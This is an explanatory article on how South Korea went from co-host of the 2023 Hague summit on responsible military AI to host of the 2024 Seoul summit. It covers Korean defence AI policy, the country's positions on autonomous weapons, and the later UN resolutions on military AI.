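# South Korea's path from co-host of the 2023 Hague summit on military AI to host of the 2024 Seoul summit

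## How South Korea became co-host of the 2023 summit

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands organised the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and the third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit produced a legally non-binding document that states could endorse.

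Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, are the best-known military use of AI, but armed forces also use it to analyse data, gather intelligence and advise commanders on decisions. In a letter to parliament on 26 January 2023, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, said they expected AI to be largely decisive in these less visible tasks. The letter is part of *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the Tweede Kamer (lower house) file on international security strategy.

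The wider scope also helped the Dutch avoid setting up a rival to the UN expert group that already dealt with autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In an earlier letter in the same file, the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022), the two ministers ruled out using the summit to take decisions on autonomous weapons outside the convention. Participants could still discuss such weapons, but the summit focused on military operations as a whole, including the preparation and decision-making that come before any use of force.

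### From a motion on new weapons to a summit on AI

The summit goes back to a Dutch parliamentary motion that does not mention AI. On 24 April 2019, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) warned in *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* that new technology would produce weapons that were cheaper, easier to make and able to kill on an unprecedented scale. Existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. The eight members of parliament asked the government to work with like-minded countries towards a treaty, or other binding international rules, on the production, placement, spread and use of these potential weapons of mass destruction.

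The government narrowed this request and then softened it. By September 2019 ministers were telling the Tweede Kamer (2019) that they would seek agreements field by field, including on AI. In October 2021 the foreign minister, Knapen, announced a conference on military AI for late 2022. He chose the topic, according to his letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021), because AI was among the most disruptive technologies and had many military uses. The stated aim was now a concrete step towards international agreements on "normative frameworks", based on existing international law, and no longer included the word "binding". Knapen also wanted to protect the Dutch technological lead and a level playing field for Dutch companies, which helps to explain why the planners wanted industry involved from the start.

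Members of parliament had asked for binding rules on new weapons of mass destruction, but the result four years later was a non-binding statement about AI. Dutch officials nonetheless regarded the motion as carried out. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), an internal memo from April, describes the statement as a first step towards international agreements.

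### The invitation to Korea

Korea appears late in this history. When Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote to parliament on 8 July 2022, they had moved the conference to early 2023, partly to fit around other international meetings. They had also begun more detailed talks with 17 countries about the conference's possible political results. They did not list the 17 or name a co-host, so the letter does not show whether Korea was already involved.

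Hoekstra announced the summit at the UN General Assembly in New York on 21 September 2022. The Dutch had already set the dates and chosen the venue, the World Forum in The Hague. The Government of the Netherlands' announcement, *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022), names the Dutch defence ministry as Hoekstra's partner and does not mention Korea. Representatives of 15 other countries attended the launch, according to Rijksoverheid's *Verslag inzet van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden gedurende de ministeriële week* (2022), the Dutch government's report to parliament on that week at the UN. The report does not name the countries.

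A week later Hoekstra was in Seoul for talks with his Korean counterpart, Park Jin. He may have invited South Korea to co-host the summit then, but there is little evidence that he did. Before the meeting a Korean foreign ministry spokesperson listed the agenda, according to Yoo's *Foreign Minister Park Jin to Hold Korea-UK Foreign Ministers' Strategic Dialogue*: follow-up to the two countries' summit talks in June, economic security in semiconductors and nuclear power, the Korean Peninsula and other regions, and cooperation on the international stage. Two months later the two governments said the ministers had discussed security and defence cooperation. Both descriptions are broad enough to include REAIM, but neither mentions it. The invitation could also have come in June 2022, when the two countries' leaders met on the margins of a NATO meeting on the 29th and their defence ministers met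 at a security conference.

The earliest firm date for South Korea's role as co-host is 17 November 2022, when President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Mark Rutte met in Seoul and agreed to "co-host the Summit on Responsible AI in the Military domain" in the Netherlands the following February. The commitment takes up half a sentence at the end of a paragraph mostly about cyberspace in Rijksoverheid's *Gezamenlijke verklaring over de totstandkoming van een strategisch partnerschap* (2022), the long joint statement that raised relations to a strategic partnership. Two days earlier, the Dutch government had presented the summit as a purely Dutch undertaking in its report on the UN week. That is weak evidence of when South Korea joined, since the report looked back to September and the Netherlands was the organiser in any case.

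The clearest account of how South Korea became co-host is one sentence in the letter of 26 January 2023, in which the ministers told the Tweede Kamer that South Korea "is benaderd en bereid gevonden" (was approached and found willing) to take on the role. The passive wording leaves out who made the approach. The natural reading is that the Dutch government asked and Korea accepted. That would count against Korea having pressed for the role, though Korea may still have hinted at its interest beforehand.

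It is not known who first proposed Korea, when, or why. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Toezegging M om de Kamer uiterlijk 15 januari 2023 te zullen informeren* (2023), an internal memo written two weeks before the January letter, lists Korea's co-hosting among the points to bring to parliament's attention, without explanation. It seems reasonable to guess that the Dutch wanted a partner outside Europe to make the summit look, and perhaps be, less European. Knapen had wanted to involve countries beyond the traditional like-minded group, because broader support would make any agreement more effective, and in the January letter the sentence about Korea ends a paragraph about involving companies, universities and other organisations from around the world. But Korea is a democracy with close ties to NATO members, so choosing it would not have taken the Dutch very far beyond the like-minded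 group.

The Dutch had been planning the summit for at least 13 months when Yoon and Rutte signed their accord, and had announced its date eight weeks before the signing. The accord therefore explains Korea's place at the summit, but not why the summit was held. *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* (Kang, 2023), a Korea Times report, can mislead on the order of events because it describes the summit as one of the measures to implement the accord.

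### What the co-host did

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the 2023 summit, and South Korea was co-host but not a joint organiser. The news release that the Government of the Netherlands issued on the closing day names Hoekstra and Ollongren as hosts. On 23 June 2023 they reported the results to parliament in a further letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023). They wrote that they had organised the summit together and that Korea's foreign minister had acted as co-host. They did not mention the Korean defence ministry as a co-host, although the Dutch defence ministry was one of the two organisers.

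Korea's own commitments were diplomatic. According to the Dutch government's official summit page, *Co-hosting the REAIM 2023 Summit*, Korea was to raise awareness of the benefits and risks of military AI, encourage the relevant parties to attend, and promote a "multi-stakeholder" approach, which gives companies, academics and civil society a place beside governments. Korea had relevant experience, having organised a large conference on cyberspace in Seoul in 2013.

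The main evidence that Korea carried out these intentions is a remark in the Dutch closing-day release. It said that Korea, like the Netherlands, had been encouraging countries to contribute actively, and that this had helped to bring in participants from all over the world. The remark was a host's thanks to its partner, and it gave no figures and no example of a country that attended because Korea asked. The Dutch accounts also do not credit Korea with a share of the budget, the programme or the drafting, so it is unclear whether it had one.

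As co-host in 2023, South Korea lent its name, its foreign minister and its diplomatic effort to a summit that the Netherlands planned and ran. The Dutch later took the supporting role themselves. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, a speech given in A Coruña as Dutch defence minister, Brekelmans (2026) called the Netherlands the initiator of the first summit and co-host of the third.

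### The Hague, 15 and 16 February 2023

About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, and 80 countries sent government delegations. The programme covered the technical features of AI, its military use and its governance, in plenary panels and more than 45 smaller sessions. The smaller sessions, most of them run by outside organisations, covered subjects including autonomous weapons, bias in AI systems, drone swarms, and AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

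The organisers linked the plenary sessions with a fictional film about a military that used AI in its command systems for tasks such as data analysis and surveillance. The film was shown in parts, each introducing a panel discussion of the choices that followed. Companies demonstrated products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub", Delft University of Technology led an academic forum, and master's students played a simulation game about the dilemmas of military AI. The summit resembled a combined trade fair and academic conference more than a treaty negotiation, and its open format suited the topic because civilian firms do most of the technical work.

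The governments produced the REAIM Call to Action, a text of 25 points, the first 16 of which set out shared views. Supporters acknowledge that they cannot fully foresee what military AI will do, and they commit to ensuring that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using it. Point 8 tries to balance the risk that a military will fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly against the risk that it will cause inadvertent harm if it adopts AI before enough research and testing. It leaves each state to decide which risk is greater in its own case.

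The last nine points contain the call itself. States are to

- build up knowledge of military AI through research, training and capacity-building,
- share good practices and lessons with one another,
- develop their own national frameworks, strategies and principles,
- keep the global dialogue going, with companies, academics and civil society included.

The text also calls on researchers to offer practical solutions and on companies to exchange good practices as far as national security and commercial secrecy allow. Its verbs are "invite", "encourage", "welcome" and "support". It prohibits nothing, sets no deadline and provides no way to check what a state has done. It does not mention autonomous weapons or nuclear weapons, although sessions at the summit dealt with both. These limited demands probably made the document easier to join. More than 50 states had joined by June 2023, including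 the United States and China.

The Dutch also used the summit to launch a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Its tasks were to raise awareness, clarify how to define military AI, and work out how to develop and deploy it responsibly and govern it effectively. Hoekstra and Ollongren described a panel of prominent people from politics, business, academia and civil society, supported by a group of academic experts. The commission was a Dutch government initiative (The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies [HCSS], 2024), but in June 2023 the ministers told the Tweede Kamer that they would settle its membership and mandate in consultation with South Korea. This is one of the few places where the Dutch papers show Korea having a say in substance, and it concerns work after the summit. The commission met in Seoul on 11 September 2024, the day after the second summit ended,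 according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea*.

In the closing session in The Hague, Park (2023), in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*, thanked the Dutch for organising the summit, urged other governments to support the Call to Action, and announced that Korea would host the second REAIM summit "in cooperation with the Netherlands". Hoekstra and Ollongren welcomed the offer because it would keep the subject on the political agenda and encourage involvement from the region. Park gave no date. The Korea Times reported that the summit would take place the following year, while Dutch officials, in their April memo, expected late 2024 or early 2025. The two governments were still discussing the date in June. Korea eventually chose 9 and 10 September 2024.

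## Korea's defence AI policy and its interest in non-binding rules

While South Korea promoted rules for military AI, its defence ministry was openly preparing to use the technology throughout the armed forces. When the Government of the Netherlands introduced Korea as co-host in 2023, it cited a Korean "Defense AI Strategy" alongside Korea's promise to support discussion of responsible use.

The ministry wrote that strategy in 2021, two years after the army opened its own AI research centre. Much of it concerned data, which secrecy rules and incompatible systems had stopped the services from sharing. The ministry has since described three stages of development. In the first, AI helps with surveillance and reconnaissance. In the second, it runs partly autonomous systems, such as drone swarms and uncrewed vehicles that fight alongside crewed ones. In the third, it supports fully autonomous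 combat systems. In 2023 most of the work was still in the first stage.

Korea publishes no total for defence AI spending. The ministry spent about 190 billion won on AI-related technology from 2017 to 2021 and expected to spend about 100 billion won (roughly $77 million) in 2023 alone. That was a sharp rise, but still less than 0.2% of that year's defence budget. A 2021 plan set a target of 1 trillion won a year by 2030 for research on AI and unmanned systems combined, with no separate figure for AI.

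### Defence Innovation 4.0 and the new centres

The strategy became part of a larger reform in 2022, when the new Yoon government began Defence Innovation 4.0, which it counts as the fourth overhaul of the armed forces since 1988. In *Defense Innovation 4.0*, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense puts stronger defences against North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles first among the plan's five aims. Another aim is a core force built around AI. The ministry's list of tasks includes setting up a Defence AI Centre by 2024 and creating a legal basis for defence AI.

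The published spending targets cover defence as a whole. The ministry wanted its budget to grow by an average of 7% a year for five years to carry out the plan, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korea Military to spend $87 billion to bolster defenses*. In April 2023 a presidential council set a goal of raising research and development to 10% of defence spending within five years, according to KED Global's *S.Korea to raise R&D's share of defense budget to 10%*. The share was already about 9%, so the planned increase was modest.

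The Defence AI Centre opened on schedule on 1 April 2024, five months before the Seoul summit. It has about 110 civilian and military staff and is based at the Agency for Defense Development, the state weapons research body in Daejeon, according to The Korea Times (2024). It mainly works on getting crewed and uncrewed systems to operate together and on giving commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield (Defense Mirror's *South Korea Launches Artificial Intelligence Research Centre for Defense*).

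On 12 October 2026 the ministry opened a second kind of centre at Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It works on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines in the real world. With Ajou University, it will train humanoid and many-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and detect hazardous chemicals. Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, gives no budget. Despite that headline, Pangyo is the first of five planned regional hubs and not Korea's first defence AI centre. The other four are

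- Yongsan, in central Seoul, for command and control, using classified military data,
- Daejeon, for AI agents, with support from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST),
- Busan, for maritime logistics,
- Yangjae, in southern Seoul, for automated target recognition for the air force.

No likely treaty on autonomous weapons would prohibit robots from clearing mines. Automated target recognition is closer to what such a treaty might restrict, although it can also help a human decide whether to fire.

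### Fewer soldiers facing North Korea

South Korea had 450,000 troops in July 2025, down from 563,000 in 2019. North Korea has up to 1.3 million (Yeung and Bae, *As South Korea's population falls, its military is shrinking rapidly*). The South Korean force was 50,000 short of what the defence ministry considers adequate (Kim, 2025, *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years*). The shortfall will be hard to close because the country's fertility rate was 0.75 children per woman in 2024, the lowest in the world. Choi Byung-ook, a professor of national security whom Yeung and Bae interviewed, expects South Korea to struggle to maintain even 350,000 troops by the 2040s.

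These numbers explain much of the interest in autonomous machines. In September 2026 the ministry requested 73.27 trillion won (about $54 billion) for 2027, roughly 8% more than the year before. According to P and Sankar in *South Korea's defence budget to exceed USD50 billion for first time*, it linked the request to a move from a troop-centred military to a technology-centred one. The request also covers reconnaissance drones and missiles to counter North Korea.

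AI can fill only part of the gap, though, because robots may reduce the number of people a unit needs but will not make a military career more attractive. About 21,000 of the missing 50,000 are non-commissioned officers, and the ministry has said that fewer men want to become officers, partly because of how the military treats its soldiers.

### The KAIST boycott

In 2018 Korea got an early indication of how foreign researchers might react to such work. On 20 February KAIST and the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems opened a joint centre for defence AI, with projects on command decisions and object tracking and recognition. Two weeks later the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote to Korea's foreign minister. It asked about reports that the centre would develop fully autonomous weapons and urged Korea to pass a law against developing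 them.

In early April more than 50 AI researchers from around the world, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit the university, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave the promise and said KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons. The researchers ended the boycott within days.

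The lasting damage was probably small, and KAIST is now a partner in the ministry's Daejeon hub. But the university had to defend itself publicly over a limit it said it already accepted. It might have avoided the boycott if it had published that limit when the centre opened.

### Korea's position on autonomous weapons

Korea had raised the issue of human control before the boycott, telling a 2015 UN meeting that it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted this statement back to the minister. Korea's later position allows more autonomy. In a submission to the United Nations dated 24 May 2024, it wrote that human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" for complying with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Compliance would instead depend on the case. Korea still wanted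 a responsible chain of human command throughout a weapon's life cycle, as well as training and safeguards.

The same submission supports a "two-tier approach", which many states favour. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with humanitarian law, for instance because they are indiscriminate, and would regulate the rest. In its own submission to the United Nations, Finland describes such inherently unlawful weapons as already illegal, so most of the practical effect would come from the rules for the remaining weapons, which Korea wants states to agree by consensus.

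Korea also wants to keep the talks in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. It called the group the "central and unique forum" in May 2024 and the "most appropriate forum" that November, in the Republic of Korea's *Working Paper* (2024). A year later, the Republic of Korea's *Working paper* (2025) warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". The choice of forum matters because the convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In its submission to the United Nations, a Pacific island state instead called for treaty negotiations in the General Assembly, where it expected faster progress.

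Korea has not voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. The 2023 committee vote was 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, and the five states against were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia (United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023). In December 2024 three states voted against that year's resolution and 15 abstained, including India, Israel, Poland and Türkiye. Korea is on neither list in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). It almost certainly voted in favour, since it had joined other states in explaining its vote. It had reservations about the extra consultations the resolution called for, and wanted them to support the expert group's work.

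The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The totals do not show how Korea voted, but Korea again joined a group of states in explaining its position.

### The defence exemption in the AI Basic Act

Korean law does not set the limits that the campaign asked for in 2018. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024, and it took full effect on 22 January 2026 (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). Article 4 excludes AI developed and used exclusively for national defence or security, as designated by presidential decree, according to Chambers' *A new era for AI*.

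The word "exclusively" matters because Korea's defence AI policy draws heavily on civilian technology. On a plain reading, a company that sells the same robot to the army and to factories could still have duties under the Act, while the Act would not apply to a system built only for the army once a decree covers it. The Korean digital rights group Jinbonet and its international partner, the Association for Progressive Communications, list the exemption among the Act's controversial points (APC and Jinbonet, 2025). It is not unusual, however, since the European Union's AI Act also excludes purely military systems. The exemption shows that this law does not restrain Korea's weapons programmes, but it does little to explain why Korea supported REAIM.

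### Do the summits take effort away from a treaty?

Campaigners for a treaty worry that summits such as REAIM let governments take credit for voluntary principles while putting off negotiations on a ban. Four days after the Hague summit, Hammelburg, a Dutch member of parliament, pressed ministers on why they had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons, given the urgency. The ministers replied in April 2023 that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach that would contribute to stronger regulation over time (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2023). They saw little support for negotiations outside the expert group and doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would work.

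In June they repeated that REAIM covers more than weapons and is not an alternative to the expert group (Tweede Kamer). Korea similarly told the United Nations in 2024 that REAIM and other initiatives should complement one another. In a later submission on military AI other than autonomous weapons, Korea listed intelligence gathering, logistics, surveillance, and command and control among the areas AI could transform.

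The reply is convincing about the formal division of work. The summits have not taken decisions away from the expert group, and a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired that group in 2024 and 2025. The division is less clear in practice. Software that picks out targets for a commander is decision support, but it becomes part of an autonomous weapon if engineers connect it to a weapon that fires by itself.

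There is also little sign that REAIM caused the delay in the UN talks, which began years before the first summit. In October 2026 Hankyoreh21's *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that wording on human control had disappeared from the draft rules. The following month, states agreed to continue the talks for another two years without committing to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The critics have a better case against the promise that REAIM would lead to stronger regulation, because all of its documents are still non-binding after three summits.

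### Did Korea want its weapons programmes left free?

A more pointed criticism is that Korea backed REAIM because non-binding principles would leave its weapons programmes free. The argument needs four premises:

1. Korea is developing weapons that a strict treaty could restrict.
2. REAIM's documents do not restrict them.
3. Korea prefers non-binding principles to a treaty.
4. Korea supported REAIM for that reason.

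Korea's plans support the first premise. The ministry has named fully autonomous combat systems as a long-term goal and is planning a hub for automated target recognition. A treaty requiring meaningful human control over each attack could affect the later stages of these plans, but the prohibition Korea supports would probably affect very little.

REAIM's documents clearly do not restrict these weapons, since none of them is binding.

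Korea's supposed preference for non-binding principles is partly documented and partly inferred. Korea defends a forum in which any state can block a treaty, and it was not among the seven countries that proposed opening negotiations before the November 2026 meeting. But it has called for some weapons to be prohibited and others regulated, and has supported the expert group's work on elements of an "instrument", a term that can include a treaty. Korea appears to resist a treaty made quickly or without the military powers, but its statements do not show that it opposes every treaty.

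The idea that Korea favoured non-binding rules to protect its weapons programmes is entirely inferred, and I would not put much weight on it. The Dutch had stopped asking for binding rules well before Korea is known to have joined, so Korea does not appear to have chosen the summit's non-binding form. In 2023 the foreign ministry handled Korea's part in the summit, and it did not coordinate closely with the defence ministry on AI ethics. That makes a joint plan to protect weapons programmes less likely.

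By 2024 the defence ministry had also become a co-host. At the Seoul summit its minister, Kim Yong Hyun, called military AI a "double-edged sword" and asked for a balanced approach. He and the foreign minister watched the Agency for Defense Development demonstrate autonomous robots, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024). Defence interests were plainly present by then, but this does not show that South Korea hosted the summit because of them.

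Korea also did not need REAIM to keep its programmes free of new limits. The consensus rule in the UN talks already made a strict treaty unlikely, and Korea could have stayed away from the summit without accepting any limits. The non-binding form probably mattered more because it let Korea co-host and publicly support responsible use, which KAIST had failed to do in time in 2018, without giving up any of the systems it was planning.

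## Korea's diplomatic aims and the step from co-host to host

Park Jin gave most of the South Korean foreign ministry's reasons for taking part in REAIM in his closing speech in The Hague on 16 February 2023. He called Korea a "leading Asian nation in AI development" that recognised the need for serious talks on military AI. The subject also matched the Yoon government's priority of building a "digital order" that promotes freedom, solidarity and human rights. Park added that the North Korean threat made military AI especially important for Korea. He said Korea would work to draw political attention to the subject and help governments, companies, academics and civil society talk to one another.

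A closing speech shows how a government wants to be seen, which may differ from why it acted. Evidence outside the speech supports some of the aims Park listed much more strongly than others.

### Standing in Asia and the "digital order"

Korea's claim to lead in Asia must rest mainly on its civilian technology industry, because in 2023 its armed forces were still using AI mostly for surveillance and reconnaissance. Park warned of a "potential tension" between countries that have AI technologies and those that do not, and expected latecomers to have reservations about any controls that kept them from developing their own. He did not say which group Korea belonged to. With strong technology companies and armed forces that were only starting to use AI, Korea could claim to understand both groups. That may have been useful to a future host, though Park did not make this argument.

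The digital order is the weakest of the stated aims. Park mentioned it in one sentence and did not explain how freedom, solidarity and human rights would translate into rules for armed forces. His successor, Cho Tae-yul, did not use the phrase when he opened the Seoul summit in September 2024. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) spoke instead of "shared values" and of the Seoul Declaration, a text on civilian AI from a different summit that May.

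### The Global Pivotal State policy

Yoon's government wanted Korea to become a "Global Pivotal State", a country that helps set international rules beyond its own region. Park did not use the term in The Hague, but Yoon did during a state visit to the Netherlands in December 2023. Yoon (2023), in *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at a Joint Press Conference*, called the Netherlands a partner that Korea needed to realise this vision and said the two countries would together take a leading role in forming norms for military AI. In Seoul, Cho explicitly connected Korea's work on AI with its "aspiration to serve as a Global Pivotal State" and described the country as an early champion of REAIM.

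There is good evidence that Korea wanted a part in writing the rules, and that its president shared the aim. The policy is too broad to explain why Korea chose military AI, since it could justify hosting almost any international meeting. Korea more likely chose military AI because the field was new and had no established leader. In older areas of arms control, the large military powers had set the terms long before.

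On the first day of the Hague summit, the Dutch ambassador in Seoul, Joanne Doornewaard, invited guests to watch the opening session at her embassy and made a similar point. According to Kang, she said REAIM showed how "smaller and medium-sized countries" could start an international discussion about future challenges. She also admitted that this part of Dutch-Korean cooperation had gone "somewhat under the radar", so if Korea wanted prestige at home from the first summit, it probably did not get much.

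### A partnership mostly about other things

The Korean-Dutch strategic partnership explains why Korea worked with the Netherlands better than it explains why Korea chose military AI as the subject. In their joint statement of November 2022, published by Rijksoverheid, Yoon and Rutte described their countries as trading nations and "middle-powers" with open, high-tech economies. They agreed to work towards a memorandum on defence cooperation and closer ties between their semiconductor industries. Yoon also asked for Dutch support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo, and Rutte promised to consider the request positively.

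A year later, Yoon made the first state visit to the Netherlands by a Korean president. The joint statement from that visit, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), has 20 points. Point 4 lists the 2023 summit among the contacts and joint work since the partnership began. In point 9, a single sentence between a paragraph on North Korea and a promise of more talks on cyber policy, the two leaders reaffirmed their cooperation on norms for military AI "by co-hosting the REAIM Summit 2024". In other points, they welcomed the defence memorandum, planned a joint committee on defence technology and announced a "semiconductor alliance" with a regular dialogue and a training programme.

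The semiconductor plans mattered far more to both economies. Yoon described the Netherlands as the world's largest producer of chipmaking equipment and Korea as a "chipmaking powerhouse". He listed the Seoul summit separately, with the cyber talks, under "technology security".

Neither statement links Korea's help with the Dutch summit to cooperation on chips, and Korea had little need to trade one for the other. Officials from both countries had already agreed to strengthen semiconductor cooperation in October 2022, before the first dated record of Korea as co-host, and each country's chip industry depended on the other's. The partnership gave REAIM a regular place on the agenda when the leaders met.

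### Earlier summits in Seoul and The Hague

In his closing speech, Park said that Korea would build on its experience of hosting the Nuclear Security Summit and the Conference on Cyberspace. The United States began the nuclear summits, at which leaders discussed keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, in Washington in 2010. Korea hosted the second in 2012, and the Netherlands hosted the third in The Hague in 2014. The cyberspace conferences, which covered online security, openness and economic growth, began in London in 2011. Korea hosted the 2013 conference, and the Netherlands hosted the next one in The Hague in 2015.

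Park's statement that Korea had organised these events "together with the Netherlands and the United States" was imprecise. He was probably thinking of the nuclear summits, which the three countries hosted in turn.

REAIM reversed the earlier order, with the Netherlands hosting first and Korea second. Officials who had handed over two summits before would have known what a handover involved, which may have made the offer easier to make and accept. But Park cited the earlier events as experience and did not present REAIM as the return of a favour. In the earlier series, Korea and the Netherlands took turns hosting something that other countries had started, whereas the Netherlands started REAIM itself and Korea was co-host from the first meeting.

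Korea often hosts an early meeting in a series that another country began, and this habit may explain more about why it hosted REAIM in 2024 than the exchange with the Dutch does. It did the same with nuclear security and cyberspace, and again in May 2024 with the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the AI safety summit that Britain had held at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Hosting the second or third meeting lets a country shape a series while it is still new, without having to persuade others that the series should exist.

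### Planning the Seoul summit

The November 2022 accord committed Korea only to the summit in the Netherlands. Park announced the next summit three months later, so the two governments probably agreed on it in between, although they may have discussed it privately before the accord.

The date took longer to settle. The April 2023 memo from the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken gave only a rough estimate of it, though Dutch officials already hoped to use the summit for the next concrete step towards international norms. By the state visit in December, the two leaders were calling it the "REAIM Summit 2024". By 3 June 2024, when South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) held a planning meeting with other government bodies, the dates were firm and the ministry had a preparatory team under an ambassador, Lee Won Ik.

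In June the ministry named Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. When Cho opened the summit on 9 September, he thanked Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as that year's co-hosts, which suggests that Kenya and Britain joined over the summer. The governments did not publish their reasons for choosing these countries. Britain was an obvious candidate because it had just organised the AI Seoul Summit with Korea. Singapore added a second Asian state, and Kenya gave the summit an African co-host, which the Hague summit had lacked.

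Korea's defence ministry also took on a formal role. The foreign ministry had represented Korea in The Hague, where the country lent diplomatic support, but the announcement of June 2024 names both ministries as hosts. Korea needed much of its defence establishment to run the Seoul summit. The planning meeting included the army, navy and air force, the Agency for Defense Development and the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a state-funded research body, as well as the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator.

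The date suited the defence ministry, which was hosting two other meetings that week. On 10 September, the second day of REAIM, the ministry received defence ministers from the member states of the UN Command, the US-led force that has helped defend South Korea since the Korean War. The Seoul Defense Dialogue, the ministry's security conference, followed on 11 and 12 September. Officials at the June meeting spoke of "synergy" among the three events. A minister or general could attend all three on one trip. That probably raised attendance at REAIM, so a senior visitor's presence does not necessarily show interest in military AI.

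The AI Seoul Summit in May dealt with civilian AI, but Lee Won Ik presented it and the military AI summit as a pair that showed Korea playing "a pivotal role" in setting international norms for AI. The two summits, held within four months of each other, let Korea claim a part in both the civilian and military debates.

### Was REAIM Yoon's project?

Yoon's name is on most of the early commitments, so Korea's interest may have depended on him. Whether that interest continued after he lost power is a test of this. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December 2024, after he briefly declared martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, won the presidential election in June 2025. Rutte had already left office in 2024, so neither leader behind the partnership was in power by then.

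The new president treated REAIM as Korea's achievement rather than his predecessor's. In *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, from September 2025, Lee listed the summit and Korea's first UN resolution on military AI among his country's contributions. He also called Korea a "responsible global leader", his own label, which is close in meaning to "Global Pivotal State".

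The partnership with the Netherlands also continued. On 11 February 2026, a week after the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, foreign and trade ministers from both countries met in Seoul for a dialogue that Yoon and Rutte had agreed to set up. The Government of the Netherlands' *Joint statement between the Minister of Foreign Affairs and the Trade Minister* (2026) welcomes the Spanish summit and calls REAIM and the UN resolutions important instruments for guiding the debate, but it does not describe Korea as a co-host in A Coruña. The resolutions are firmer evidence of Korea's continuing role, because Korea had to draft a text and find votes every year.

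### Three UN resolutions

Five weeks after the Seoul summit, Korea and the Netherlands submitted a draft resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament and international security. The committee votes on drafts in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them again, usually in December. The record of the draft, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), lists 22 initial sponsors, including the United States and all five hosts and co-hosts of the Seoul summit.

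The committee adopted the text on 6 November 2024 and the Assembly did so on 24 December. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. HCSS gives the vote as 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, which is most likely the count in the full Assembly. In *First resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), South Korea's mission to the UN credited the momentum from the country's two AI summits that year, which is plausible given the timing. The resolution is weaker evidence that Korea's commitment will last, however, because Yoon was still in charge when his diplomats drafted it.

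The second resolution is a better test. Lee's government submitted it with the Dutch in 2025, and the committee adopted it on 6 November. In December the Assembly approved it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

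The American vote made the issue more diplomatically sensitive for Korea, which relies on the United States for its defence. The United States had sponsored the 2024 text, but a year later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it objected that the new one could begin an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of military AI. Korea nevertheless put forward a third resolution in 2026, which the First Committee adopted on 30 October with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the Korean government's website.

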